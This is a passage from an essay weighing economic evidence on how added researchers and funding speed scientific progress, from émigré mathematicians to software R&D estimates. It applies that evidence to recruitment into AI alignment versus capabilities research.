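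The proportional comparison is more reliable because such differences cancel, as they do for headcount. Only a fiftyfold gap in elasticity could offset a fiftyfold gap in budget. The elasticities in the table vary only about tenfold, from about 0.1 to about 1, even though they cover both whole fields and single laboratories and come from methods of varying quality.

Bertolotti and colleagues come closest to comparing fields. They asked why some major fields produce more than others, and found that how well resources reach the most productive people mattered more than the number of researchers, their productivity or their resources. But they assumed constant returns for each researcher and did not estimate whether small fields respond differently to funding.

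Nearly all this evidence comes from established sciences with graduate programmes, journals and experienced supervisors. In a young field, the first extra money might go towards developing these, or towards persuading scientists to change topics, which *The Elasticity of Science* found to be expensive. The field's elasticity could then be low for some years and rise later, a pattern that a study of chemistry departments would not reveal.

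## What happens when researchers enter, leave or change fields

Scientists tend to join fields that look promising, so it is hard to tell whether a field speeds up because people joined it or people joined because it was about to speed up. Economists can get around this problem by studying a few historical events that had little to do with the prospects of the fields they affected. Political upheavals drove scientists into new countries, and early deaths removed leading figures from their subjects. Economists can compare the affected fields with similar ones that were unaffected.

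### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

For decades the Soviet Union kept its mathematicians apart from the West. They needed special permission to publish abroad, and officials opened their letters. Soviet and Western mathematicians came to specialise in different areas. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 papers in statistics for every American one. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States.

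Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, used this difference in specialities to form a comparison group. They followed 29,392 mathematicians who had worked mainly in the United States before 1990 and measured how closely each mathematician's earlier papers matched the Soviet mix of topics. Those with a close match suddenly had more expert competitors than those with a poor match. The émigrés were few but very productive, averaging 27 papers each from 1992 to 2008, compared with about 7 for the Americans. The émigrés' share of papers reached about 12 percent in the ten most Soviet fields and stayed below 4 percent in the ten most American ones.

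The Americans with overlapping interests did worse. After 1992, a mathematician whose work matched the Soviet pattern perfectly published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose work was unrelated. Over 17 years this adds up to 2.2 papers, about a third of what the average American published. The most exposed quarter also wrote nearly a fifth fewer papers in the most-cited tenth. Those who coauthored with an émigré avoided this drop in highly cited papers, but did not gain either. Young mathematicians suffered most. Among those with less than ten years' experience, a perfect match roughly tripled the rate at which they stopped publishing.

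To see what happened to total output, Borjas and Doran projected how many papers each group of Americans would have written if their careers had continued as before.

| Papers a year, 1992–1999 | Most exposed quarter | Middle half | Least exposed quarter | Soviet émigrés | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected | 5,062 | 3,519 | 901 | – | 9,482 |
| Actual | 4,015 | 3,607 | 1,253 | 371 | 9,245 |

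The Americans published about 600 fewer papers a year than projected, and the émigrés made up for 371 of those. The remaining shortfall is within the statistical error. Under a second projection, for 1992 to 2008, the total rises by 284 papers a year, which is also within the error. Borjas and Doran conclude that the émigrés mostly replaced work that Americans would otherwise have done.

That conclusion fits the 1990s better than the longer period. The 95 percent margin of error around the second projection runs from a loss of about 40 papers a year to a gain of about 610. The émigrés themselves wrote about 430 papers a year, which is within that range, so the data for the longer period can't rule out that all of those papers added to the total. The data also reveal little about the effect of headcount, because 336 people enlarged the American community by only about 1 percent. If output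 had risen in proportion, the gain would have been roughly 100 papers a year, too few to detect with either projection.

The number of people paid to do mathematics hardly changed. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in departments that train PhD students rose from 6,008 to 6,147. In the 82 highest-ranked departments, it fell from 3,740 to 3,613. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle into American universities, and all of them refused. In 1991, 12 percent of new American PhDs in mathematics were unemployed.

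More people were therefore applying for about the same number of jobs, so the study is weak evidence that the researcher elasticity λ is low in mathematics. It is good evidence that a larger supply of able researchers may not enlarge a field at all.

Borjas and Doran repeated the analysis for other countries and found that, among the ten with the most mathematicians, exposed researchers lost more where more émigrés had settled. They also lost more where they published in the same journals as foreigners, which suggests that they were competing for journal space and readers' attention as well as posts. The pattern is much weaker across all 26 countries studied. Israel took in 122 émigrés, equal to 12 percent of its mathematicians, but the estimated loss there is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

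In a companion paper, *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2012) found that some American mathematicians responded by moving away from the fields that received many émigrés. A hundred arrivals in a crowded field may therefore raise its headcount by fewer than a hundred, although the people who leave can still do useful work elsewhere.

### Refugee chemists and American patents

In April 1933 the new Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants "not of Aryan descent", including university professors. By 1941, 93 of the 535 chemists who taught at German and Austrian universities had lost their posts, and 26 of the 93 went on to work in the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) studied what happened to American patents in these émigrés' fields.

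Moser and colleagues took the 166 US patent classes in which any German or Austrian academic chemist held a patent between 1920 and 1970. The émigrés had patents in 60 of these classes, and the other 106 served as the comparison group. In the émigré classes, American inventors received an average of 149 patents per class each year before 1933 and 287 afterwards. In the comparison classes, the average rose from 218 to 249. After adjusting for the age of each class, patents by foreigners and other differences, they estimate that the arrivals raised American patenting in their fields by 31 percent. They left the émigrés' own patents out of the count.

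The émigrés could have chosen to work in fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore made a second estimate based on the fields in which the dismissed chemists had held patents before 1933, including chemists who never came to America. The chemists' choice of those fields can't have depended on which ones would later grow in the United States. This method gives a higher figure, an increase of 71 percent. Antisemitism may have made the simpler estimate too low by keeping many émigrés out of the most promising jobs.

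As in mathematics, established American inventors did not benefit. Those who had specialised in the émigrés' fields became, if anything, slightly less likely to patent. The growth came from people entering these fields. About 58 more Americans a year took out their first patent in each émigré class, an increase of 35 percent. Three-quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes before.

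Some entrants had direct ties to the émigrés. Forty-seven people shared a patent with an émigré, and this group went from 8 patents in the 166 classes before 1933 to 568 afterwards, mostly in the émigrés' fields. The 154 people who shared patents with members of that group went from 131 to 1,529. The émigrés' influence can't explain the whole rise, because people who patent together are probably unusually inventive already, and many of these co-inventors were too young to have patented before 1933. But the timing fits a slow transfer of skill. The co-inventors' patents increased most after 1940, and the overall effect peaked in the 1950s and early 1960s.

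The estimated effect seems too large for 26 professors to have caused alone. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes comes to about 4,500 a year, though some patents may count in more than one class. Moser and colleagues point out that the professors belonged to a wider movement that included younger chemists working in the same fields, so the estimate probably captures the influence of many more people. When they allow each class to continue on its own earlier trend, the yearly estimates also become much less precise. The direction of the effect seems more certain than its estimated size of 31 percent.

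Patents rose 31 percent and entrants rose 35 percent, which would suggest an elasticity not far below 1. This estimate is rough, because an inventor counts as an entrant by taking out a patent, so the two figures are bound to move together.

### Why the two cases differ

Both studies found that newcomers did not make the people already in their fields more productive. They disagree about total output, partly because they counted different people. Borjas and Doran counted the émigrés and the Americans who had already published by 1989. They left out anyone who began publishing later, and new people accounted for nearly all the growth in chemistry.

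Borjas and Doran examined doctoral students separately. Students whose advisers were émigrés published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than others, but students of Americans with Soviet-style interests published less than before. Since only 3 percent of students had an émigré adviser, the average student's output probably fell slightly. The comparison covers only output per student, so it doesn't show whether the émigrés drew more students into mathematics. Even if they did, those students would have faced the same shortage of jobs.

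The chemists also entered a field with more room to grow than mathematics. Companies could hire more chemists if their inventions made money, and the patent office has no annual limit on the number of patents it can grant. University mathematics had a nearly fixed number of posts, and its journals had limited space. The Depression made it hard for the refugees to find work, but American chemical research expanded greatly over the following decades.

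The number of posts seems to explain the difference between the two cases better than new ideas do, though two cases are too few to be sure. New ideas could have mattered because American inventors had been relatively weak in the émigrés' fields, so the refugees brought knowledge that few people in the country had. Borjas and Doran, by contrast, measured losses among Americans who already worked on the same topics as the Soviet newcomers, where another expert was likely to add the least new knowledge. Yet Soviet mathematics also contained plenty that was new to Americans. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, had spent 20 years stuck on a problem that nobody in America could help with until a visiting Soviet mathematician did, and the share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. If new ideas were enough to make a field grow, mathematics should have grown more than it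 did.

### When leading scientists die

A field can also change when somebody leaves it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. Each had been active in several narrow subfields, defined by the content of papers. The study compared 3,076 of these subfields with 31,142 others in which similar scientists had survived. The subfields were very small, typically containing about 60 papers at the time of the death.

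After a star researcher died, their former co-authors published about 21 percent fewer papers in the subfield, while other researchers published nearly 9 percent more. Total output, excluding the star's own papers, rose by about 5 percent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Within five years, the other researchers had fully made up for the co-authors' decline.

The kind of work changed more than the amount. Papers by people who had never worked with the star increased most among the most highly cited. The number in the top 1 percent of all biomedical papers by citations rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not increase. Most of the authors behind the growth had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its central topics but drew on newer research from outside it and were less likely to cite the star.

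Few of the stars had formal power to keep outsiders away. Only three of the 452 had sat on a government funding panel in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders preferred not to challenge a dominant figure, since the increase in entry was larger where the star had been more eminent. Entry also seems to have been weaker where the star's collaborators sat on funding panels, or where researchers mostly worked with one another, but these differences are usually too small to be statistically reliable.

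This means that the value of adding a researcher can depend on more than the field's size. A subfield led by one school of thought may gain little from another person trained in that school and a lot from an outsider with different methods. A small field also isn't necessarily open to outsiders. However, the entrants came largely from other areas of medicine, and the study doesn't measure what those areas lost when these researchers shifted their attention.

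Dismissals in Nazi Germany provide a second test of what a field loses when people leave. Borjas and Doran describe earlier work by Fabian Waldinger, who also studied the refugee chemists. He found that doctoral students did worse after their universities lost distinguished professors, but the professors' remaining colleagues became no less productive. Losing an eminent researcher apparently hurts beginners much more than it hurts experienced colleagues.

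### The price of changing topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) often tries to move scientists on purpose, by setting aside grants for a particular disease or method. None of the events above shows what it takes to do this. LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) points out that it was unclear whether scientists changed their plans to win such money, or what it cost, although funders had long assumed that they would.

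The economist Kyle Myers estimated the cost of getting scientists to change topics from how they responded to these targeted grants. According to the 2018 version of *The Elasticity of Science*, moving a scientist's topic by one standard deviation, which Myers considers a small change, takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Scientists are far more likely to apply when a grant is close to their existing work, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research.

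At that price, moving a hundred established scientists would cost $100 million a year, nearly as much as all philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024. Not all of that money would be wasted, because it also pays for research. The published version of *The Elasticity of Science* adds that more productive scientists tend to pursue targeted grants, and that their extra output may more than repay the cost. The cost of moving an NIH scientist is also a poor guide to the cost of moving a capabilities researcher to alignment. The NIH scientist may have a laboratory and staff built around one topic, while the capabilities researcher can keep many of the same tools.

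Scientists who change topic are usually less likely to write a highly cited paper. Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, scored millions of papers by how much their references differed from those in the same author's earlier work. Of the papers closest to the author's previous research, 7.4 percent ranked among the most-cited 5 percent in their field and year, compared with 2.2 percent of those furthest away. The gap has grown over the past five decades and appears in nearly every field, and in patents as well as papers.

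Researchers may change topic because their old work was going badly, which would exaggerate the penalty for switching. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at researchers whom outside events had pushed or pulled in a new direction, and still found a substantial penalty. Part of it may reflect reputation, since fewer people are waiting to read a newcomer's papers. But large moves also led to fewer successful publications, so reputation probably doesn't explain the whole penalty.

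This is compatible with the success of the outsiders who entered dead scientists' subfields, because the studies compare different things. A researcher may do worse in a new field than in a familiar one, while the field still gains from a few outsiders who bring something it lacked. Those outsiders also chose when and where to enter, so a recruitment campaign that persuades people to move further than they would have chosen will probably have weaker results.

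The penalty matters for alignment mainly when recruits are established scientists. It matters much less for the hundred newly trained people in the worked example, who have no long record in another subject.

### Coronavirus research in 2020

Before 2020, coronaviruses were a minor speciality, but the pandemic drew in researchers from almost every field. Ioannidis and colleagues (2021), in *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature*, counted 210,183 COVID-19 publications by 720,801 authors up to August 2021. Some specialists in each of the 174 scientific subfields they examined had published on the disease.

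*Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research* (Jung et al., 2021) compared 686 COVID-19 clinical articles with earlier articles from the same journals. The typical COVID-19 article was accepted 13 days after submission, compared with 110 days for the earlier ones, and its methods were worse on average for every type of study. Urgency explains some of this, because a weak result during an epidemic may be more useful than a strong one a year later.

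The speed is harder to defend where many teams ran similar studies that were all too small. *Trends in COVID-19 therapeutic clinical trials* (Bugin and Woodcock, 2021) found that only about 5 percent of the treatment groups in registered trials were in trials that were both randomised and large enough to give a clear answer. Hospitals around the world ran separate small trials of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, while the British RECOVERY trial enrolled thousands of patients under a single plan. By June 2020, RECOVERY had shown that hydroxychloroquine didn't help patients in hospital, and that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

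More researchers brought more useful results, but many of the researchers contributed very little because nobody coordinated their work. Counting papers or people would greatly overstate the gain. This case cannot be used to estimate λ because governments also spent huge sums, relaxed rules and gave researchers access to millions of patients.

Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines before the end of 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. The vaccines' designers relied on years of earlier work on related coronaviruses by a fairly small number of specialists. Those specialists already knew which part of the virus to target and how to stabilise it, which the many researchers who joined in 2020 would otherwise have had to work out first. Adding many people late can't make up for the time some research takes, so a researcher who joins a small field early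 may do more to prepare for a crisis than several who join during one.

### Posts and mentors in alignment

Like American mathematics in the 1990s, alignment may have more able applicants than posts, because a few funders pay for much of the work outside companies and universities. But the number of posts in alignment is far from fixed. At 21 percent annual growth, a field of 1,000 adds about 210 researchers a year, whereas the mathematics departments grew by a little over 2 percent in four years. Publishing doesn't seem to be a bottleneck either, since the number of safety papers at the main conferences has risen quickly. In both respects, alignment looks more like chemistry after 1933.

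Capabilities has even more room for newcomers, since companies can create posts whenever they expect the work to pay. This difference could undermine the proportional claim. Suppose all hundred newcomers to capabilities fill additional posts, but ninety of the hundred who join alignment take jobs that somebody equally good would have filled. Alignment still grows by 1 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for capabilities. With the same elasticity in both fields, alignment loses its advantage only if fewer than two of its hundred newcomers add to its headcount. That could happen for a year or two if funding stopped growing, but it doesn't fit the field's recent history.

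The absolute gain is much easier to eliminate. If newcomers fill ten additional posts in alignment and a hundred in capabilities, each of the ten must produce ten times as much as each of the hundred for the two fields to gain equally. Someone who wants alignment to benefit from more recruits therefore has good reason to fund posts as well as training.

Alignment is small, like the subfields whose star scientists died, and it may also depend on a few prominent people and organisations. It is too young to have the settled canon that Chu and Evans found in large fields. Outsiders appear to be contributing, since most safety papers at the main conferences have no visible connection with the dedicated safety organisations. As with coronavirus research, though, it is unclear how often different groups repeat the same work.

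Alignment differs most from the two cases of immigration in its shortage of mentors. The Soviet mathematicians and the refugee chemists were already accomplished researchers (the chemists were 45 on average when the dismissals began), so they could supervise others soon after they arrived. Most people who join alignment through a training programme need supervision themselves.

Suppose each beginner takes up a tenth of an experienced researcher's time. A hundred beginners then use ten researcher-years annually, which is 1 percent of the time available in a field of 1,000 and 0.02 percent in a field of 50,000. Spread across all of alignment, the smaller field, this loss of time is small next to a 10 percent increase in headcount. But if only a hundred people in the field can supervise, they lose a tenth of their working time, and their own research is probably the most valuable. The newcomers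 may add little in their first year and a good deal later, once some of them can supervise too. In American chemistry that took a decade or more, though most alignment research needs less training than chemistry did.

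## Estimates from the history of technologies and AI software

Economists have also tracked individual technologies over decades, comparing the research effort on each with how fast it improved. These studies cover far more research than studies of a few hundred émigrés' arrival or a leading scientist's death, and some cover AI software. They are better evidence of what a lasting rise in effort eventually achieves than of what an extra researcher achieves now.

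### Chips, crops and the whole economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the yearly growth of a technology divided by the number of people working to improve it. If a thousand people raise crop yields by 2 percent a year, and a generation later it takes two thousand to do the same, research productivity has halved. The paper mostly estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of highly educated workers.

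Computer chips are the best example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, or about 35 percent growth a year. By 2014, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell for corn and for the American economy as a whole. Research effort in the United States has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) has not grown any faster.

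| Case | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn, two versions | 1969–2009 | −6.2% and −9.9% | 4.5 and 7.2 | 0.22 and 0.14 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.29 |

The values of β assume that λ is 1, which means that to keep improving at a constant percentage rate, a field needs β percent more researchers for every 1 percent its technology has advanced. For chips that is only 0.2 percent, so chips have by far the best long-run returns of the three, even though their research productivity fell faster than the whole economy's. It fell quickly because demand for better chips kept drawing in researchers, who advanced the technology a great deal. A steep fall in research productivity is therefore weak evidence that a field has run out of ideas.

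The decline was common but not universal. Research productivity fell at more than 85 percent of the listed American companies in the sample. In two categories of cancer research, it rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas get easier to find at first and harder later. If alignment is still in the early stage when ideas are getting easier to find, its β may be low or even negative for a while, and extra effort now would have unusually lasting effects.

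### Why research productivity fell

Bloom and colleagues infer the flow of ideas from improvements in yields, chips or incomes. A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk objects that factors other than a lack of ideas can hold back these improvements. Plant breeders might produce better seeds every year, but if farmers don't buy them, yields will stall and the breeders will look unproductive.

The Asterisk essay relies on work by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who counted patents instead. They found that the average American firm's patents per dollar of research spending had risen by 50 percent since 1977, though the data vary too much to be sure of any rise. Breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, had tripled per dollar. The average patent's stock market value had fallen. The essay concludes that researchers are as inventive as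 ever and that markets have become worse at rewarding the most productive firms.

The argument is stronger for the whole economy than for chips, because engineers can count the transistors on a chip regardless of which company wins the most customers. Patents are also an imperfect measure of ideas because, as Erdil and colleagues point out, changes in patent law can alter the number of patents without any change in research.

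Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises a technology by a constant percentage, and they admit that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Engineers may well make as many inventions per dollar as they did in 1977, with each one adding a smaller percentage to an already far advanced technology.

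Ekerdt and Wu attribute much of the decline to recruitment. In a 2024 draft, they estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college. They infer ability from pay. People who moved from research into other graduate jobs earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that researchers close to leaving are less able than average.

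A 2026 appendix by Ekerdt and Wu provides more direct evidence. Inventors who first patented in the 2010s received over 40 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent. Scientists and engineers in a younger generation also scored lower on an aptitude test than those in an older one, while other workers' scores hardly changed. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the patent result has other explanations, such as that newer inventors may gain less from experience because there is more to learn.

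If average ability has fallen that much, effective research effort has grown more slowly than headcount, so the same progress came from less effort than headcount would suggest. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that correcting for this makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high. That is equivalent to raising r for the American economy from about 0.3 to between 0.5 and 0.6.

### Chess programs and other software

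Erdil and colleagues applied the idea production function to software. Their model treated progress as partly random, with small fluctuations and occasional jumps. They searched for the values of λ and β that made the observed history most likely, then repeated the search on a hundred resampled versions of the data to gauge the uncertainty in these estimates.

Erdil and colleagues' best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers publish the gain in playing strength from each update, which Erdil and colleagues converted into efficiency gains. A gain of 99 points on the Elo scale, which rates chess players, is worth about as much as doubling the computing time. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day to check proposed changes.

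Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second, a common shortcut, gives an r of 2.4, while the full method gives 0.83. The shortcut works when effort and efficiency have both grown steadily for a long time, but Stockfish's history was much less regular. In 2020, for example, its efficiency jumped when developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

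For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement, such as a doubling of efficiency every nine months in computer vision. They measured effort by the number of people who had published on the subject. A single rate can't determine both λ and β, so they began with deliberately vague assumptions about the two values and calculated how far the data narrowed them. The table gives the middle estimate and the range that has a 90 percent probability of containing the true value. The ranges for chess are calculated from the published standard errors.

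| Software | Period | r | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 0.83 (0.58 to 1.07) | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.52) |
| *Starting assumption for the rows below* | | 1 (0.03 to 37.5) | 1 (0.08 to 12.7) |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 1.41 (0.29 to 6.02) |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | 1.48 (0.27 to 6.65) |
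| Solvers for logic problems | 1997–2018 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | 2.14 (0.39 to 11.3) |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | 1.26 (0.22 to 5.77) |

The returns look much better for software than for crops or the whole economy. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of this work, puts more weight on chess than on the other four because the chess data are the best. It also warns that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, so software might have advanced more slowly without better computers.

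Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used these estimates to ask whether AI systems that took over AI research would improve themselves faster and faster, which in this model requires an r above 1. Forethought raised Epoch's figures because they leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training. Its best guess for r was about 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if the amount of computing hardware stayed fixed. Each of these adjustments rests mostly on judgement and could change r by a factor of about two.

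Anson Ho, one of Erdil's co-authors, later argued in a paper with Parker Whitfill that the data are too weak to support such conclusions. They estimated r for language models from the number of papers on language processing, and again got a central value above 1 with a wide range. But this count misses effort from other parts of AI. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers, and much of the inspiration for these came from computer vision. Counting every vision paper too would not solve this, because most have nothing to do with language.

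They also tried a measure based on one company, OpenAI. From late 2022 to 2025, its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the computing needed to train a model of a given quality fell to about a third of its previous level each year. With a weight of two-thirds on computing and one-third on staff, r is just below 1. This measure leaves out university researchers, whose work OpenAI often builds on. Their numbers and computing have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise the estimate.

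Ho and Whitfill conclude that further analysis of the same data would add little and that experiments are now the best next step. Someone could give randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they improve an algorithm. Another experiment could test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments will settle the question, partly because only a few companies can afford tests at the largest scale.

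One of their objections is that economists designed the model for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, whereas automated research could multiply those inputs by thousands. This matters less for recruitment, because adding a hundred people to a field of 1,000 is well within the range of ordinary growth.

### The same r from different elasticities

Most of this research estimates r much more precisely than λ. In computer vision, the top of the 90 percent range for r is about three times the bottom, but for λ it is about twenty times. The effect of adding researchers on a field's rate of progress depends on λ.

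Suppose a field's headcount grows by 21 percent a year and its technology improves by 10 percent a year, so r is 0.5. A λ of 1 and a β of 2 would fit this history perfectly, meaning that extra people help a great deal but progress soon gets harder. The history would fit equally well if λ were 0.2 and β were 0.4, in which case extra people help only a little and progress gets harder more slowly.

| | λ = 1, β = 2 | λ = 0.2, β = 0.4 |
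|---|---|---|
| r | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Yearly progress when headcount grows by 21% a year | 10% | 10% |
| Immediate speed-up from 100 more people in a field of 1,000 | 10% | 1.9% |
| Immediate speed-up from 100 more people in a field of 50,000 | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Lead after ten years if the field of 1,000 stays 10% larger than it would have been | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| Eventual lead if it stays 10% larger | 4.9% | 4.9% |

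Both pairs give the same eventual lead, because it depends only on r. But most of that lead appears within ten years under the first pair and takes several decades under the second. Someone who wants alignment to be ready before dangerous AI arrives would care far more about this timing than about the eventual lead.

The value of λ could also differ between alignment and capabilities even if r were the same in both. If alignment had a λ of 0.02 and a β of 0.04, its r would still be 0.5, but a hundred new researchers would speed it up slightly less than they would speed up capabilities with a λ of 1. So even a firm estimate that r is high in alignment would not prove that extra researchers help much today.

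The same ambiguity affects the figures for chips. Bloom and colleagues assume a λ of 1 and get a β of 0.2, but a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.1 would fit the same steady growth. Under the second pair, chip companies duplicate a lot of one another's work, and the difficulty of finding new ideas rises even more slowly.

When researchers and technology both grow steadily, the two series are so closely correlated that no method can separate their effects on the speed of progress. Statisticians call this multicollinearity. If the correlation between their logarithms is ρ, the effective number of observations for separating λ from β shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). In the data that Bloom and colleagues used for the American economy, ρ is 0.974, so Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data are worth only about three.

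Estimating λ from these data, instead of assuming that it was 1, gave 1.33 with a standard error of about 0.8, which was too imprecise to rule out zero. But as long as λ was above zero, r stayed close to 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06.

A sudden change in headcount would separate the two parameters. If the number of researchers doubled overnight, progress would become twice as fast with a λ of 1 but only 15 percent faster with a λ of 0.2, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. The Stockfish data are more informative than most because the number of tests rose and fell while the program kept improving. The arrival of émigrés and the dismissal of researchers can help for the same reason, although few such events change a whole field's headcount by more than a few percent.

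### Evidence on λ alone

The chess estimate of 0.39 is the most precise value of λ for software. It implies that doubling the number of tests makes progress about 31 percent faster. Adding either developers or computers can increase the number of tests, so the estimate mixes the effects of people and machines. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, and Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for that.

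The middle estimates for the other four kinds of software are all above 1, which would mean that doubling the researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill consider values above 1 unrealistic and attribute them to a lack of data. Erdil and colleagues also cite a 2020 review of many studies by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort. The review and the estimates for university departments, where adding scientists raised the number of papers somewhat less than proportionally, suggest that λ is usually below 1 and well above zero.

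None of these studies covers alignment, and their methods would be hard to apply to it without an agreed measure of progress. The usual measures of effort and output also cover different groups of people. For example, dividing the growth rate of safety papers by that of staff at dedicated safety organisations gives an r of 4 or 5, but this is meaningless because most of the papers come from people outside those organisations. A better count might fix this but still leave λ unknown, because the field has grown fairly steadily.

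Suppose someone who knew almost nothing about either field applied the vague starting assumption of Erdil and colleagues to λ in both, treating the two values as independent. They would put the chance that λ in capabilities is more than fifty times λ in alignment at about 4 percent. For the elevenfold gap that would matter if conference papers are the right measure of size, the chance is about one in eight.

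These chances are probably too high for two ordinary fields, because the starting assumption allows values of λ far outside the range economists have found. They could be too low if there is a particular reason to expect a very small λ in alignment, most plausibly a shortage of computing power.

### Computing power as a second input

Economists often model research that needs both people and computers with a Cobb–Douglas function:

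research input = L^(1−ε) · K^ε

where L is the number of researchers, K is the computing available for experiments, and ε is the percentage by which research input rises when computing rises by one percent. Ho and Whitfill set ε at about two-thirds for companies like OpenAI. They estimate that computing makes up between 59 and 75 percent of research spending there, and in a competitive market an input's share of spending should match its contribution.

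Suppose that doubling both researchers and computing makes capabilities progress 52 percent faster, so the exponent on research input is 0.6. Doubling only the researchers then makes it 15 percent faster, and doubling only the computing makes it 32 percent faster. In this example, λ is 0.2, not 0.6. Ho and Whitfill make the same correction to r by dividing their estimates by three, which brings all of them below 1.

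This initially seems to favour alignment. If alignment organisations spend only a fifth of their budgets on computing, the same reasoning gives them a λ of 0.48. A hundred new researchers would then speed up alignment by 4.7 percent or capabilities by 0.04 percent, and alignment's advantage would grow from fiftyfold to more than a hundredfold.

But the reasoning assumes that organisations buy as much computing as their research can profitably use. A non-profit may spend little on computing because its researchers don't need much, or because it can't raise the money. In the second case, its small computing budget would be a sign that extra people achieve very little.

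How much a shortage of computing matters depends on how well researchers' work can replace it. Researchers with few computers can plan each experiment more carefully, check the code for mistakes before running it, or work out an answer on paper. If this works well, researchers and computing are substitutes. If every new idea needs its own large experiment, they are complements, like lorries and drivers, and adding researchers only makes the wait for computers longer.

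Ho and Whitfill report that in a 2025 study by Whitfill and Wu, researchers and computing appeared to be substitutes if the size of an experiment did not matter, but were very strong complements if useful experiments had to be about as large as the training runs of the most advanced models. Size could have this effect because the leading models keep growing. A company whose computing grows tenfold can run ten times as many small experiments, but no more full-sized ones if training a leading model also takes ten times as much computing.

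The next table shows what this means for a field that is short of computing. Each entry is the percentage by which research input rises when the number of researchers rises by one percent. The entries assume that this figure is one-third of a percent in a field with all the computing it would choose to buy. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers and computing can replace each other. They are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

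| σ | Enough computing per researcher | A quarter of that | A tenth of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.008 | 0.0005 |

(The formula is 1 / (1 + 2x^(1/σ − 1)), where x is 4 if researchers have a quarter of the computing they need and 10 if they have a tenth.)

In a field with enough computing, σ doesn't change the effect of adding a few researchers, but it matters for very large increases, such as millions of AI systems doing research on a fixed number of chips. In a field short of computing, σ can greatly change the effect of adding even one researcher. If σ is 0.25, extra researchers with just under a quarter of the computing they need add only a fiftieth as much as they would with enough, which cancels alignment's advantage over a well-supplied field fifty times its size. If σ is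 0.5, the shortage must be 75-fold to cancel that advantage. If researchers can easily substitute for computing, a shortage makes each extra researcher more valuable.

Capabilities researchers may also be short of computing, despite the leading companies' large budgets, because they want to run far larger experiments. Alignment loses its advantage only if its researchers are much shorter of computing, relative to their needs, than capabilities researchers are. If a funder also pays for the new researchers' computing, so that researchers and computing both grow by 10 percent, alignment research speeds up by about 6 percent in this example, whatever the value of σ.

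### How much computing alignment needs

Alignment researchers who test a theory on paper, design an evaluation or study the inside of a small public model can do a lot with little computing. Many people who write safety papers probably work at universities, which have far less computing than the leading companies. That so many of them have found projects suggests that some useful work does not require experiments at the largest scale. But some of them may have chosen topics that needed little computing over topics that mattered more.

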